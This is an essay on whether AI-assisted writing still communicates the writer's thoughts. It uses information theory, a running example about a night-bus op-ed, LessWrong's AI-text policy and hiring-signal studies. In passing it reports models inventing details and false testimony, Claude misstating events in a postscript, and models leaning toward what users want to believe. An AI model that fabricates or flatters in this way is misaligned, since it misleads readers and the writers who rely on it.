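Clayton Ramsey, a computer scientist, thinks that readers would be better off with the prompt the writer typed than with the chatbot's output. He grades students' assignments and sees many answers plainly pasted from a chatbot. In *I'd rather read the prompt*, he says that the main reason to write is to communicate original thoughts, and that a model only obscures them. As a test, he gave Google's Gemini the paragraph containing his thesis and asked it to finish the essay, and it produced 234 words that mostly repeated the paragraph. He concludes that the output "has less substance than the prompt", in a passage that Hidde also quotes in *The human input is more interesting*.

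*just posting some prompts*, a LessWrong post, quotes two others who favor sharing the prompt. Jacob Falkovich concedes that a model writes well enough if you tell it exactly what you want to say, to whom and why, but he asks why only Claude should hear that explanation. Byrne Hobart wants the prompt so that his own chatbot can write an essay suited to his interests.

Information theory can make the claim precise. The mutual information between two things, written I(X;Y), is how much learning one of them reduces your uncertainty about the other, on average. The unit is the bit, which is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let W be what Ruth has in mind, P her prompt and T the text that comes back. If the model knows nothing about her except the prompt, then

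I(W;T) ≤ I(W;P)

A reader can't learn more about Ruth's thoughts from the page than from the prompt, because the prompt is the model's only source of information about them. The model may lose or blur some of that information when it writes the page.

The proof is short. What P and T together reveal about W is the same whichever you read first, so

I(W;P) + I(W;T|P) = I(W;T) + I(W;P|T)

where the bar means "given that you already know". Someone who has read the prompt learns nothing further about Ruth from the page, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, because on average learning something never leaves you more uncertain. Therefore I(W;P) is at least as large as I(W;T).

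Suppose Ruth is equally likely to hold any of four views: keep the bus as it is, replace it with a minibus, move it to midnight, or scrap it. Finding out which one she holds takes two bits of information. The prompt in version E, "write an op-ed against cutting the night bus", rules out only the last view, which gives about 0.4 bits. The model may still return a passionate page demanding a full-size bus at 11.40. A neighbour who takes the page as Ruth's own view will think she has learned both bits, but most of that information is the model's guess.

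When a model writes a paragraph from a short prompt, it has to supply most of the information. English prose carries roughly one bit of information per character, because so much of it is predictable. The prompt "Write an opinion piece against cutting the night bus, mentioning that hospital staff need it" has 15 words and about 90 characters, so it carries roughly 90 bits. A 150-word paragraph carries roughly 900. Even if the paragraph keeps everything in the prompt, about nine tenths of its information comes from the model.

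Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turn this kind of calculation into a measure. They use a language model to work out how surprising a text is, first without the human's input and then with it. A text y that the model would produce with probability p(y) has a surprise of

I(y) = −log p(y)

and I(y|x) is the same quantity when the model has also seen the human input x. The human contribution is the share of the surprise that the input removes:

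human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

If Ruth's paragraph has 900 bits of surprise without her prompt and 810 with it, she contributed 10%.

To test the measure, the researchers had several older models produce paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems from different amounts of human material. Scores were highest when a model polished a full text and fell when it worked from only a summary, a title or, except for the poems, a subject. People asked which of two texts had more human contribution agreed with the measure 95.93% of the time, although the researchers had left out pairs with close scores. In real ChatGPT conversations, one request to rewrite a text scored 92.86% and one for creative writing scored 16.14%.

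The measure tracks what Ruth put into the prompt, which may not be her own thinking. If she pasted in a bus company leaflet and asked for a light rewrite, she would score very well without contributing an idea of her own. Xie and colleagues warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality. They add that selecting and editing AI output may also be a significant creative contribution.

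### What the prompt leaves out

Selection and editing are a problem for Ramsey's argument, because they let Ruth add her thoughts to the text without putting them in the prompt. If she asks for eight drafts and picks one, her choice adds at most 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of eight. Each edit she accepts or rejects adds at most 1 more. If she goes through 40 suggested edits, she adds at most 43 bits in total, nearly half as much as the 15-word prompt.

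These figures are upper limits. If the eight drafts are almost the same, Ruth's choice between them reveals very little about her. If she accepts 95% of edits regardless of their content, each decision carries about 0.3 bits. Readers also never see the drafts she rejected, so they may not recover even that much. But bits don't measure importance. If Ruth rejects a draft because it would mean settling for a minibus, that single decision could matter more to the council than all 40 edits.

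The inequality also assumes that the model has no information about the writer beyond the prompt. If Ruth's chatbot has access to an earlier conversation about walking home after a late shift, the page can include something true about her that a neighbour who read only the prompt would miss.

A text can also contain more than a reader will take in. Ruth's recording in version C contains everything in the tidied page and more, including her pauses and the point where she changes her mind, but few neighbours would listen to 20 minutes of it over the noise of a bus. The model can only lose information about Ruth by cutting the recording down, yet someone with two minutes to spare may learn more from the shorter version. Prompts can also contain things the writer has good reason to keep private, such as what she thinks of her manager.

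W's biggest omission is that it covers only the writer's mind, while readers often want to know about the world. A model can add information that needn't be in the prompt, such as the cost of a similar route in the next town or an explanation of how councils fund night buses. Collier answers that anybody can ask Claude about anything at any time, so a writer should offer something readers couldn't get that way. But most readers won't ask, and many wouldn't know what to ask.

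The prompts in *just posting some prompts* support both sides. One is a request for a comparison of criminal law in 11 listed Western countries, on topics such as bail, entrapment and double jeopardy. It contains no law, so a reader who wants to know the rules on bail in Denmark needs the report. Another is a request for a report on whether conscious AI systems should inherit the world's resources. In it, the author already distinguishes a hard version of that view, that people should be eliminated as inefficient, from a soft version, that AI systems should only be given rights. A reader who wants to know what the author thinks could read this prompt instead of the report.

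Sharing the prompt isn't always possible. The author could recover only a few of the original prompts. For each of the others, there was only a "research spec" that Claude had written from the lost prompt. As a result, much of what the post offers in place of AI-generated text is also AI-generated.

If AI-generated text is too long for what it says, a reader can have another model summarise it. Oxide considers models superb at summarising, but tells staff not to let a summary replace reading where people expect a real reader, as with job applications. Askitas, in a discussion paper for the labour economics institute IZA, asks why anyone should write a text if people read only its GPT-generated summary.

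A summary does save time, which takes much of the force out of the complaint that reading now costs more than writing. But it is one more step in the same chain. If S is a summary made only from the page, then

I(W;S) ≤ I(W;T)

so the neighbour can't get back anything about Ruth that the page has lost. With version D, the best she can hope for is the six bullet points that Ruth started with, and Ruth could have sent her those. With version E, the summary may well keep the model's invented nurses, because they are the most memorable thing on the page.

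## The view that human involvement comes in degrees

Many people who defend writing with AI have in mind a more careful case than version E, the page Ruth posted unread, which they would condemn. Suppose Ruth spends two weeks counting passengers on the 11.40 and gets an average of 31. She gives a model her counts, the hospital's shift times, an account of the night she had to walk home, and the minibus proposal she wants to answer. The model writes a page. She reads it line by line, deletes a claim about crime that she can't support, and asks for a new ending because the first one sounds like an advertisement. When a councillor calls about the figure of 31, she can explain how she got it.

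Most of the complaints so far don't apply to this page. Ruth believes what it says, has grounds for it, can answer questions about it, and has spent far longer on it than any reader will. A neighbour who reads it learns something true about the bus and about Ruth. Only the wording comes from the model, so anyone who thinks the page fails to communicate has to explain why the neighbour needed the wording to be Ruth's own.

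### A scale of involvement

One published scale sorts writing with AI into five levels. Its author has moderate confidence in the levels and less in the boundaries between them.

| Level | What the person and the model do | Ruth's versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person writes without AI, apart from an ordinary spellchecker | A |
| 2 | The person writes, and the model corrects grammar or suggests synonyms | B, perhaps C |
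| 3 | The two go back and forth: the model offers an outline or objections, or drafts a section that the person largely rewrites | None |
| 4 | The model drafts most of the prose from the person's thesis and notes, and the person edits and approves it | D |
| 5 | The person supplies a prompt, and the model does the rest, including any revisions | E |

Ruth would be at level 3 if she had asked a model for the best arguments for scrapping the bus and then written her own page to answer them. Version C is hard to place because she spoke nearly all the words, which suggests level 2, but turning a rambling recording into paragraphs goes beyond correcting grammar. The imagined case where she spends four hours prompting belongs at level 5 with version E, because the model made every revision.

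The scale's author concedes that a detailed prompt at level 5 can give a writer more control than a quick edit at level 4. Suppose Ruth dictates 400 words of instructions and posts the resulting 500-word page unchanged, which is level 5. At about one bit per character, she has supplied some 2,400 bits. For a level 4 page, suppose she writes a 15-word prompt, or about 90 bits, and replaces five words in the 500-word result. Picking one word out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and choosing its replacement from 1,000 plausible words takes another 10, so the five changes add fewer than 100. By this rough calculation, the level 4 page contains less than a tenth as much information from Ruth as the level 5 page.

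The five changes do suggest that she read the page, though, and the long prompt doesn't. A model could follow all 400 words and still add the two nurses. A writer can have a lot of control over a text without knowing what is in it, or know what is in it without having much control, and readers can't tell which from a single number from 1 to 5.

*Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) divides writing into seven tasks instead of levels. Authors can often delegate putting settled content into grammatical sentences. Making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect is riskier to delegate, because people learn and discover things by doing it. The other tasks are producing alternatives, criticising and revising, selecting and verifying, designing the narrative, and practising for the future.

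Fourie, an economist, also models how cheap drafting changes an author's work. If a version of an argument takes c_v hours to produce and c_s hours to check, an author with B hours can examine

n = B / (c_v + c_s)

versions. With 40 hours, seven to produce each version and one to check it, she can examine five. If a model cuts production to one hour, she can examine 20, and checking takes up half her time instead of an eighth. Even if drafts cost nothing, she could check only 40. The author may work just as hard as before, but more of the work is judging.

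Fourie argues that the order of the tasks matters too. She imagines a historian with a document that the standard explanation can't account for. If the historian asks for a draft before stating the problem in her own words, the model will usually return a clear version of the standard explanation, and she may spend her time improving the wrong account. Fourie acknowledges that nobody has tested this prediction on scholars, but recommends that authors write their own account first and delegate the language afterwards.

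### Curation, voice and density

Łukasz Stafiniak, who blogs as lukstafi, wrote his reply to Mills with Claude. He develops philosophical articles in conversations that last several hours, drawing on years of reading about the mind, and publishes them under Claude's name. He thinks elegant prose was never good evidence of careful thought, since academic philosophy contains plenty of well-written muddle and some original ideas in nearly unreadable prose. He adds that expertise can make writing harder, because an expert sees many connections at once and has to put them in sequence for a newcomer, which he says Claude is good at.

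He acknowledges as a drawback that some of the arguments, examples and citations come from Claude. He keeps them because they are interesting, not because he would have written them, and calls this closer to curation than to authorship. He also thinks Mills worries about the wrong failure, because current models do more than polish a vague idea. They build a coherent picture that leans towards what the user would like to be true, and this can mislead even people who thought carefully before prompting.

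In the postscript to Stafiniak's reply, Claude wrote that a friend had challenged the pair after reading a draft. Stafiniak added a note in brackets saying that Claude had jumped to conclusions and the friend hadn't seen the article. No reader could have caught that mistake. The friend had asked who takes responsibility for the sentences, as distinct from the ideas. Stafiniak grants that readers can normally judge how firmly an author holds a claim by how strongly the sentence states it, and that co-writing makes this harder. He suggests that authors mark which theses they would defend under pressure and which they are only trying out.

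Curation suits speculative philosophy, where readers can test the arguments themselves. It would work poorly for Ruth's page, because the council wants to know what a passenger thinks and couldn't tell her own reasons from those she kept because they were interesting.

Awomosu, in *Writing Was Never a Test of Who Could Think*, argues that what matters is whether the writer brought a voice and can tell when the prose has gone flat, not how much a machine was involved. A person who talks for 20 minutes on a walk and has a model turn the recording into paragraphs relies on the model as heavily as someone who pastes the answer to a one-line prompt, but the first text has much of its author in it and the second has none.

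Awomosu looked at more than 40 online communities and found many other methods. Some people give a model their own draft and ask it to attack the argument. Others ask for an outline to react against, or use a model for research but include none of its sentences in the final text. A few train a model on their old writing. Awomosu tried this and got a caricature that exaggerated every verbal tic.

Awomosu concludes that most people don't just paste what the model gives them. But people who discuss their writing methods on forums probably care about writing more than most. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, who had less reason to care, usually left the model's paragraph unchanged.

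*Where AI assistance ends and the writer begins* replaces percentages with questions about whose experience, position and voice are on the page. A spellchecker can check every word without affecting any of these, while a model that answers "what do you think about this?" may supply few of the words but still supply the position. The essay's author sometimes has a model draft, but only after settling on a position. Readers can test whether a writer had a position first by asking them to defend a paragraph, extend the argument, or say what they would concede. This seems a better test than any scale, though most readers will never be able to question the writer.

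In *Don't feed me AI slop*, Goedecke judges the text rather than the writer. Goedecke now accepts people passing off AI-generated content as their own, disclosed or not, if it is as dense as what a competent human would have written. Six months earlier, Goedecke had concluded that people should never do this. A colleague who has a model expand "can u add caching" into a three-paragraph email fails the new test, because the model pads the email with remarks such as the point that caching avoids unnecessary work. Someone who had looked into the problem would write that the service fetches the user's settings again on every request, which adds about 20 milliseconds. A model could also write that sentence if somebody found the facts first.

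By this standard, version D fails if a whole page contains only Ruth's original six points, while the page with the passenger counts passes. Density isn't enough, since "the driver left two nurses at the stop" is dense but made up in version E. Goedecke does require lists of facts to be accurate. The rule also permits text with no human involvement if an AI agent investigates and reports its findings concisely, so a person can accept Goedecke's conclusion without believing that human involvement matters for its own sake.

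### Editors, ghostwriters and speechwriters

Daniel Kodsi, who edits The Philosophers' Magazine, thinks AI is no different in principle from the help writers have always had, such as teachers, editors, friends, dictionaries, style guides and stock phrases. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) quotes him as concluding that AI is "simply another such support". He argues that since the point of writing is to communicate, readers should first ask whether a text is true, useful or worth reading, and that who first produced a given sentence matters less.

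Kodsi's magazine, The Philosophers' Magazine, later published much the same case at greater length in *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), under the byline ChatGPT 5.4. The article adds that nobody thinks a calculation is better for having been done longhand, and that words get their meaning from a shared public language, whatever the writer was thinking. Readers can weigh these arguments without trusting ChatGPT, which is a point in Kodsi's favour. But they can't expect the model to defend the arguments later, because a note at the end announced that it would be retired two weeks after publication.

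Kodsi's list groups together very different amounts of help. Ruth can't get an opinion about minibuses from a dictionary, but she can get one by giving a model a short prompt. Similarly, a doctor who has told a patient to walk more will care whether she used a walking stick or took a taxi, though both help her get around.

Whether a model is comparable to an editor depends on what the writer asks it to do. Parry points out in *actually, AI is making you a bad writer* that good editors judge the work and help the writer improve it, so a mentor who offers guidance without judgement isn't much use. A model is therefore a poor editor if it only reassures Ruth, but it may be a decent one if she asks it to find the weaknesses in her case.

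Kodsi says that in academic writing the research matters, not who did it, and that assistants, editors and reviewers already shape published papers. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* replies that publication exposes researchers to correction by their peers. If a method is faulty, somebody has to change how they work, but in several scandals authors have blamed their assistants or co-authors instead.

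This is a good reason for authors to understand how they reached their results, but a weaker reason for them to compose each sentence themselves. Fourie used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for drafting and revision, among other things. He then checked the cited claims against their sources and accepted responsibility for any errors, so other economists know whom to correct. By contrast, *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT* argues that the "process note" in Gunkel's paper gives up responsibility for the text.

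Ghostwriting is a closer precedent for version D, because a ghostwriter also supplies the wording. Readers tolerate it in celebrity memoirs. But a good ghostwriter would interview Ruth, understand her answers, and ask how she knows that the bus carries sixty people. The ghostwriter could also refuse to write that a councillor took a bribe, and could explain what Ruth had said if the story later turned out to be false. A model given six bullet points will usually write the page without questioning them.

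Some of this difference comes from how people use models. Ruth can tell a model to interview her before it writes anything, and models do refuse some requests. But a model has no reputation in the town to protect, and it can't ring the bus company a week later to check a lingering doubt, so Ruth would have to do all the worrying herself. The precedent therefore supports a writer who has answered hard questions about her material much more than one who approved a page because it sounded right.

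People do not accept ghostwriting everywhere, either. A student who hires a ghostwriter is cheating, and a wife who discovers that her husband paid someone to write his love letters will probably mind. Speechwriting is easier to accept because audiences expect it and because the politician has to say every word aloud. She at least knows what is in the speech, whereas Ruth does not know what is in version E.

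A person who writes with AI could also be compared to an academic supervisor. The journal Philosophy & Public Affairs knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares the process to how "a heavy-handed supervisor" writes with a PhD student in some fields. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts, which is clearly more than approving a finished text. A PhD student, however, could defend her share of the paper at a conference, or tell her supervisor that his thesis was wrong and she wanted her name off the paper. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal decided within weeks to ban such content.

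### Dictated drafts

Milton was blind and dictated *Paradise Lost*, and nobody credits the poem to the people who wrote it down. Defenders of AI writing sometimes claim the same status for their own texts because the idea was theirs. O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, objects that this treats expression as a clerical task done after thinking, when ideas are usually vague until someone puts them into words. The objection works against version D, where the model did most of the expressing, but has little force against version C, because Ruth had already found the words when she spoke.

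Between these cases, a model does more than transcribe but doesn't write the whole text itself. People argued about such uses on LessWrong in March 2026, when the site began requiring authors to put text that a model had written or substantially revised into marked blocks. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of language models, asked whether the rule applied to posts that began as dictation.

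Nanda dictates a rough draft and gives the audio to Google's Gemini, along with samples of past writing and instructions to preserve the voice. Gemini helps sort out the recording's clumsy wording, changes of mind, reminders, and additions to earlier sections. Nanda then edits the result until happy with it. Nanda had written several popular posts this way, with editing that ranged from light to heavy. Nanda complained that readers would take a marked block to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore", and suggested tags that show how much AI was involved.

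The reply was that tags would defeat the purpose of the policy, which was to keep posts as testimony. Posts on the site should often include remarks like "I was surprised by X". If a model invented some of these remarks and the author really felt others, a label of "50% AI written" doesn't help the reader tell them apart. According to the reply, no amount of editing can usually restore such a text. This goes too far, because Nanda knows which surprises were real and can delete the invented ones. But a reader can't tell from the tag whether Nanda did this.

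Nanda next proposed that authors declare they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. Most of the phrasing was Nanda's own, and Nanda would cut any false testimony the model added. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but had "been surprised by how bad people are" at judging whether they met it. Authors who thought they met the standard could message the team for a second opinion before publishing.

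The moderators did not object to the four posts Nanda linked. One considered transcribing dictated drafts a completely different use of AI and said it needed no block if the later editing was light. For that moderator, heavy editing began somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Another reply gave a more useful test, which was that a post is fine if the author could be asked "Why are you so confident in [proposition X]?" without finding that the model had written something the author doesn't endorse. All four posts scored 0.0 on the site's AI-text detector, though that shows only that the prose didn't look like a model's. Nanda said a rule allowing text "written or dictated by a human" would be acceptable, and got a favourable answer.

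The moderators rejected labels that show the degree of human involvement, but their verdict on the four posts depended on it. They accepted a post even though all of it had gone through Gemini, because Nanda had contributed so much beforehand and had checked the output.

### Second-language and disabled writers

The case for AI help is strongest when the difficulty of writing is unrelated to the quality of the thought. Fourie describes a researcher with good data who reads English fluently but needs three hours to write a page that takes a native speaker one. Reviewers still send her manuscripts back with complaints about the language. A model can remove most of these difficulties without changing her evidence.

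Goedecke makes an exception for translation, even when the writer doesn't disclose it, because the reader is still talking to the writer, who has only asked the model to put her own response into English. Many people draft partly in English, where they feel sure of it, and partly in their own language, then have a model turn the mixture into fluent English.

Awomosu argues that writers with dyslexia can dictate to a model to get past a barrier that has nothing to do with their thinking. Open Library of Humanities accepts in its *AI policy* that disabled authors sometimes need AI dictation and transcription, provided that AI didn't generate the main argument or methodology wholesale. Even a LessWrong commenter who would be happy to see AI-assisted writing banned from the site might exempt transcription and machine translation.

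A harder case is a commenter on LessWrong who uses Claude to turn the output of a "kind of weird" brain into "normal speak". In one discussion, a comment they wrote with Claude's help got 13 upvotes, and one they wrote without it got 1. Two comments are very little evidence, but readers plausibly do pass over good ideas in unusual prose. However, the commenter also estimates that Claude does 40–50% of their thinking, which is far more than translation.

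Writers who need the most help from AI may also find its output hardest to check. Fourie's researcher reads English well, so she would notice if a model changed "may cause" to "causes", but a writer with weaker English might not. That writer could have a second model translate the page back into their own language or, better, ask a bilingual colleague to read it. A dyslexic writer can have software read the page aloud. Approving a text still means less when the person can't easily tell what it says, though that is no reason to deny them the help.

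### How well people judge their own part

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* concedes that its objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. TsviBT reasons that thinking about a text can make it truer only if you would make the changes you thought of, and expects anyone who reads AI text this way to change a lot. In a reply to a commenter, TsviBT added that the objection also weakens if a person leaves a text alone because its points were right, after checking it hard enough that they would have changed any of a dozen or a hundred points had it been wrong.

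On this account, the number of edits is a poor measure of involvement. Suppose Ruth checks a page that makes 20 claims, two of them false. If she catches nine errors in ten, 0.2 false claims will survive on average. If she catches one in five, 1.6 will. But if the page had been correct from the start, she would have posted it unchanged in either case, and counting edits would not have shown how carefully she checked it. Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, wants people to improve AI text before they post it. That is sensible for most drafts, but it would exclude a page that a thorough check had found to need no changes.

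Ruth doesn't know what share of the false sentences in a draft she catches. She could find out by having a friend plant ten of them, but hardly anyone does this, so writers go by how confident they feel. The LessWrong moderators think this confidence is often misplaced. They saw well-regarded users make the same mistake as newcomers, though less often. But their sample is skewed, because they notice AI-heavy posts that read badly, while posts like Nanda's pass without anyone counting them as successes.

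Another user in the same discussion gives a better reason for doubt. This person also dictated posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and edited the results. Two thirds of the way through a long series, they saw no loss of quality and said they would be "very sad" to have to put it all in marked blocks. Later they reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them "basically useless", and replaced nearly every sentence by hand. They didn't blame Claude. The drafts had seemed clear because the author already understood the ideas, but would have made little sense to almost anyone else. Authors who write everything themselves make this mistake too, but they have more chances to notice it while writing.

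Even a perfect fact-check doesn't show whether the writer would have chosen the same words. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doubts that even experts know everything that shapes their choice of words. A person who approves a model's sentence might have phrased it slightly differently without knowing why, and readers would have received a different signal. This hardly matters for the average of 31 passengers, but it could matter a good deal for a sentence about how Ruth felt on the walk home, which she might approve as accurate even though she would never have written it.

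## Whether cheap writing has stopped telling readers anything

Readers rarely see a writer check a page, so they guess from the text how much knowledge and care went into it. Guessing was easier when good writing always took work. The best evidence of what readers have lost comes from hiring, where employers' choices and the quality of the resulting work are both recorded.

### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence shared a Nobel prize for explaining how people can prove things about themselves that others can't see. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), they may do so through visible actions that take money, time or effort. Spence's example was education, and a job application works the same way.

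Suppose 30% of the applicants for a job are able, the rest are weak, and the employer can't tell which are which. A letter tailored to the job costs an able applicant $10 of effort, because she knows the work and quickly sees what the employer needs. It costs a weak applicant $40. Being thought able is worth $25 to either. An able applicant therefore gains $15 by writing, while a weak one would lose $15, so only the able write. An employer who gets a letter knows the sender is able, even if nothing in the letter is useful.

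Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $1 for everyone. Weak applicants write too, since passing for able would leave them $24 ahead. By Bayes' rule,

P(able | letter) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

which is what the employer believed before opening the letter.

Once employers catch on, nobody gets the full $25. Suppose an applicant who looks 30% likely to be able gets 30% of that, or $7.50. An applicant who doesn't send a letter now looks weak and gets nothing, so everybody sends one, and employers can no longer learn anything from the letters. After spending $1 on writing, every applicant is left with $6.50, whereas before the able were left with $15 and the weak with nothing. Applicants are $2 better off on average, because their average spending on writing has fallen from $3 to $1.

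The letters were informative because $25 lies between $10 and $40, not simply because they took effort. If a letter had cost every applicant $5, everyone would have written one, and the employer would have learned nothing from their effort. This is a problem for the complaint that AI-generated text wastes readers' time because nobody worked on it. Readers learn something from a writer's work only if that work is easier for people who have something to offer.

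AI can also do damage when only some applicants use it. If half of the weak applicants do, the probability that a letter's sender is able is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%. The employer can't tell how a letter was written, so an able applicant who wrote hers without AI is also judged to have a 46% chance of being able.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether real applications worked like this. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so a little information beyond the price is very useful to them. The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July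 2024.

Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood its goal. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got zero on the tailoring questions. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

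Even such small amounts of effort were informative. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, when the average price was about $149. Workers who spent longer on their proposals scored higher and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert accounted for time spent, the link between scores and five-star ratings shrank by about 41%, so a good part of what employers could learn from a proposal was how much effort the worker had put into it.

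In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the 18-point scale, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024 the value of a one standard deviation increase in a proposal's score had fallen from $26 to $15, and scores no longer predicted five-star work. Time spent on a proposal still predicted it almost as well as before, but employers can't see how long a proposal took. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

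Employers were therefore still paying for tailoring when it no longer predicted anything about the work. Some may have been slow to notice, or may have valued proposals that showed what the worker planned to do.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how much a reader could learn about a worker's ability from the old proposals. Because ability can't be observed directly, they inferred it from the price and effort each worker chose, using a model in which effort is easier for abler workers, as in Spence's theory. Scores had a correlation of 0.55 with this estimated ability, so differences in scores accounted for about 30% (0.55 squared) of the differences in ability. The workers' other visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3%. These figures depend on the model, which assumes that proposals were signals of the kind Spence described.

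### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert's most striking results come from a simulation and have not been observed on the site. They took their model of the market before ChatGPT and removed all signal from written proposals, so workers could compete only on price, and employers could see only prices and characteristics such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

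The real effect by 2024 was probably smaller, since employers still gave proposals some weight. In the simulation, employers also have no new way to identify good workers.

The simulation changes who gets hired, but total surplus, the combined gains of workers and employers, falls by only 1%. Workers' surplus falls by 4%, while employers' rises slightly. Abler workers on the site tend to need more money to take a job, so they lose out when everyone competes on price. The average winning price falls from $108 to $103, which roughly makes up for the weaker work that employers get. Workers save the time they used to spend on proposals, and the less able workers who replace abler ones tend to have lower costs. About 40% of jobs are filled either way.

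The 1% would be little comfort to an able freelancer, because it doesn't show the large shift of work from people like her to people who are worse at the job.

### What employers did when the tool arrived

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what employers did with 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site, over eight months around the tool's launch. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply, by how much a letter used the job post's distinctive words.

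The researchers first compared workers who gained access to the tool with workers who didn't, before and after the launch. Access made letters more tailored by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool made them more tailored by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, which narrowed the differences employers had relied on.

The link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) then weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. These results compare the whole market before and after the launch, so they are less reliable than the comparison between workers. GPT-4 came out only a month before the tool and could account for part of the change. But the drop came in the first month after the launch, and it was larger among employers who had recently hired someone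 on the site (51%) than among those who hadn't (28.5%).

The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool. It also fell by 36% for the other letters, much as the example of the hand-written letter would suggest. Some of the workers who sent those other letters may have used ChatGPT instead, but the rest benefited less from writing their own letters because other people had stopped doing so.

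Employers instead relied more on work histories. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the share of jobs filled, or the share completed. That is reassuring, although it doesn't show that the people hired were as able as before.

Workers sent over 75% of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not have caused the increase. Still, the result fits the view that a person can add something useful to a model's draft.

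### Telling experts from non-experts

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that checked readers' judgements against a known fact about each writer, which neither study of Freelancer.com could do. In the experiment, 343 people wrote job or start-up pitches, half of them in a field where the writer had experience and half in a field where they had none. Each person wrote without ChatGPT and then revised with it. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew which writers had been able to use ChatGPT.

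ChatGPT improved the pitches and made them more alike. Evaluators got worse at identifying which writers were experts, although their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in errors at 4% to 9%. The increase in the simplest measure, average squared error, was too small to distinguish from chance. This measure averages the squared gap between an evaluator's estimate and the truth, which counts as 1 for an expert and 0 for anyone else.

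Even without ChatGPT, the pitches weren't much help to evaluators. Their average squared error was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by ignoring the pitches and answering 50% every time. They rated experts' pitches slightly higher, but put far too much trust in their impressions. People who miss being able to judge a writer by a page may be overestimating how well they did it.

### Scientific papers

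Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar loss in science. They studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before journals have reviewed them, and looked for statistical traces of AI in the abstracts. They scored the writing for complexity, which rises with sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published each paper by June 2024.

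More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal, so it isn't only a result of which papers had been published.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, so the papers it detects will include many whose authors left the text largely unchanged. The most convoluted of these may be the ones whose authors did the least. If so, the reversal has more to do with careless use than with AI itself. Complexity is also a strange thing to want from prose, since many readers would call the paper with shorter words better written.

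A reader who knows that a model helped write a paper can still use elaborate phrasing to judge it, by treating the phrasing as a bad sign instead of a good one. A reader who doesn't know whether a model helped can't tell which it is, and would do better to ignore it. Reviewers are losing this shortcut for judging papers just as they need it more, because authors who took up AI went on to post between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive.

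Admissions essays resemble cover letters. A 2022 study by Gandil and Leuven, cited by Galdin and Silbert, found that the essays were an important signal of students' quality. Cui and colleagues suggest that AI could do more harm in admissions than on Freelancer.com, because applicants have no reviews from past customers. However, universities also see grades, so they would still have other evidence of applicants' quality.

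Letters to officials show how much people care as well as what they know. A councillor who got 30 letters about Ruth's night bus used to know that 30 people cared enough to spend an evening writing. If AI lets people write a letter in a minute, some of the senders might hardly notice if the bus stopped running. The letters would still show that 30 people had taken a side, and the councillor could find out who cared most by seeing who came to the council meeting.

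### Whether polish was a fair signal

Good prose was partly evidence of ability, but also of having grown up speaking English. In the study of preprints, the biggest increase in output after taking up AI was among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who posted 43% to 89% more papers. Those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24% to 46% more. Names are a crude guide to first language, and more papers aren't necessarily better papers, but you would expect a large difference if writing in English had been holding people back.

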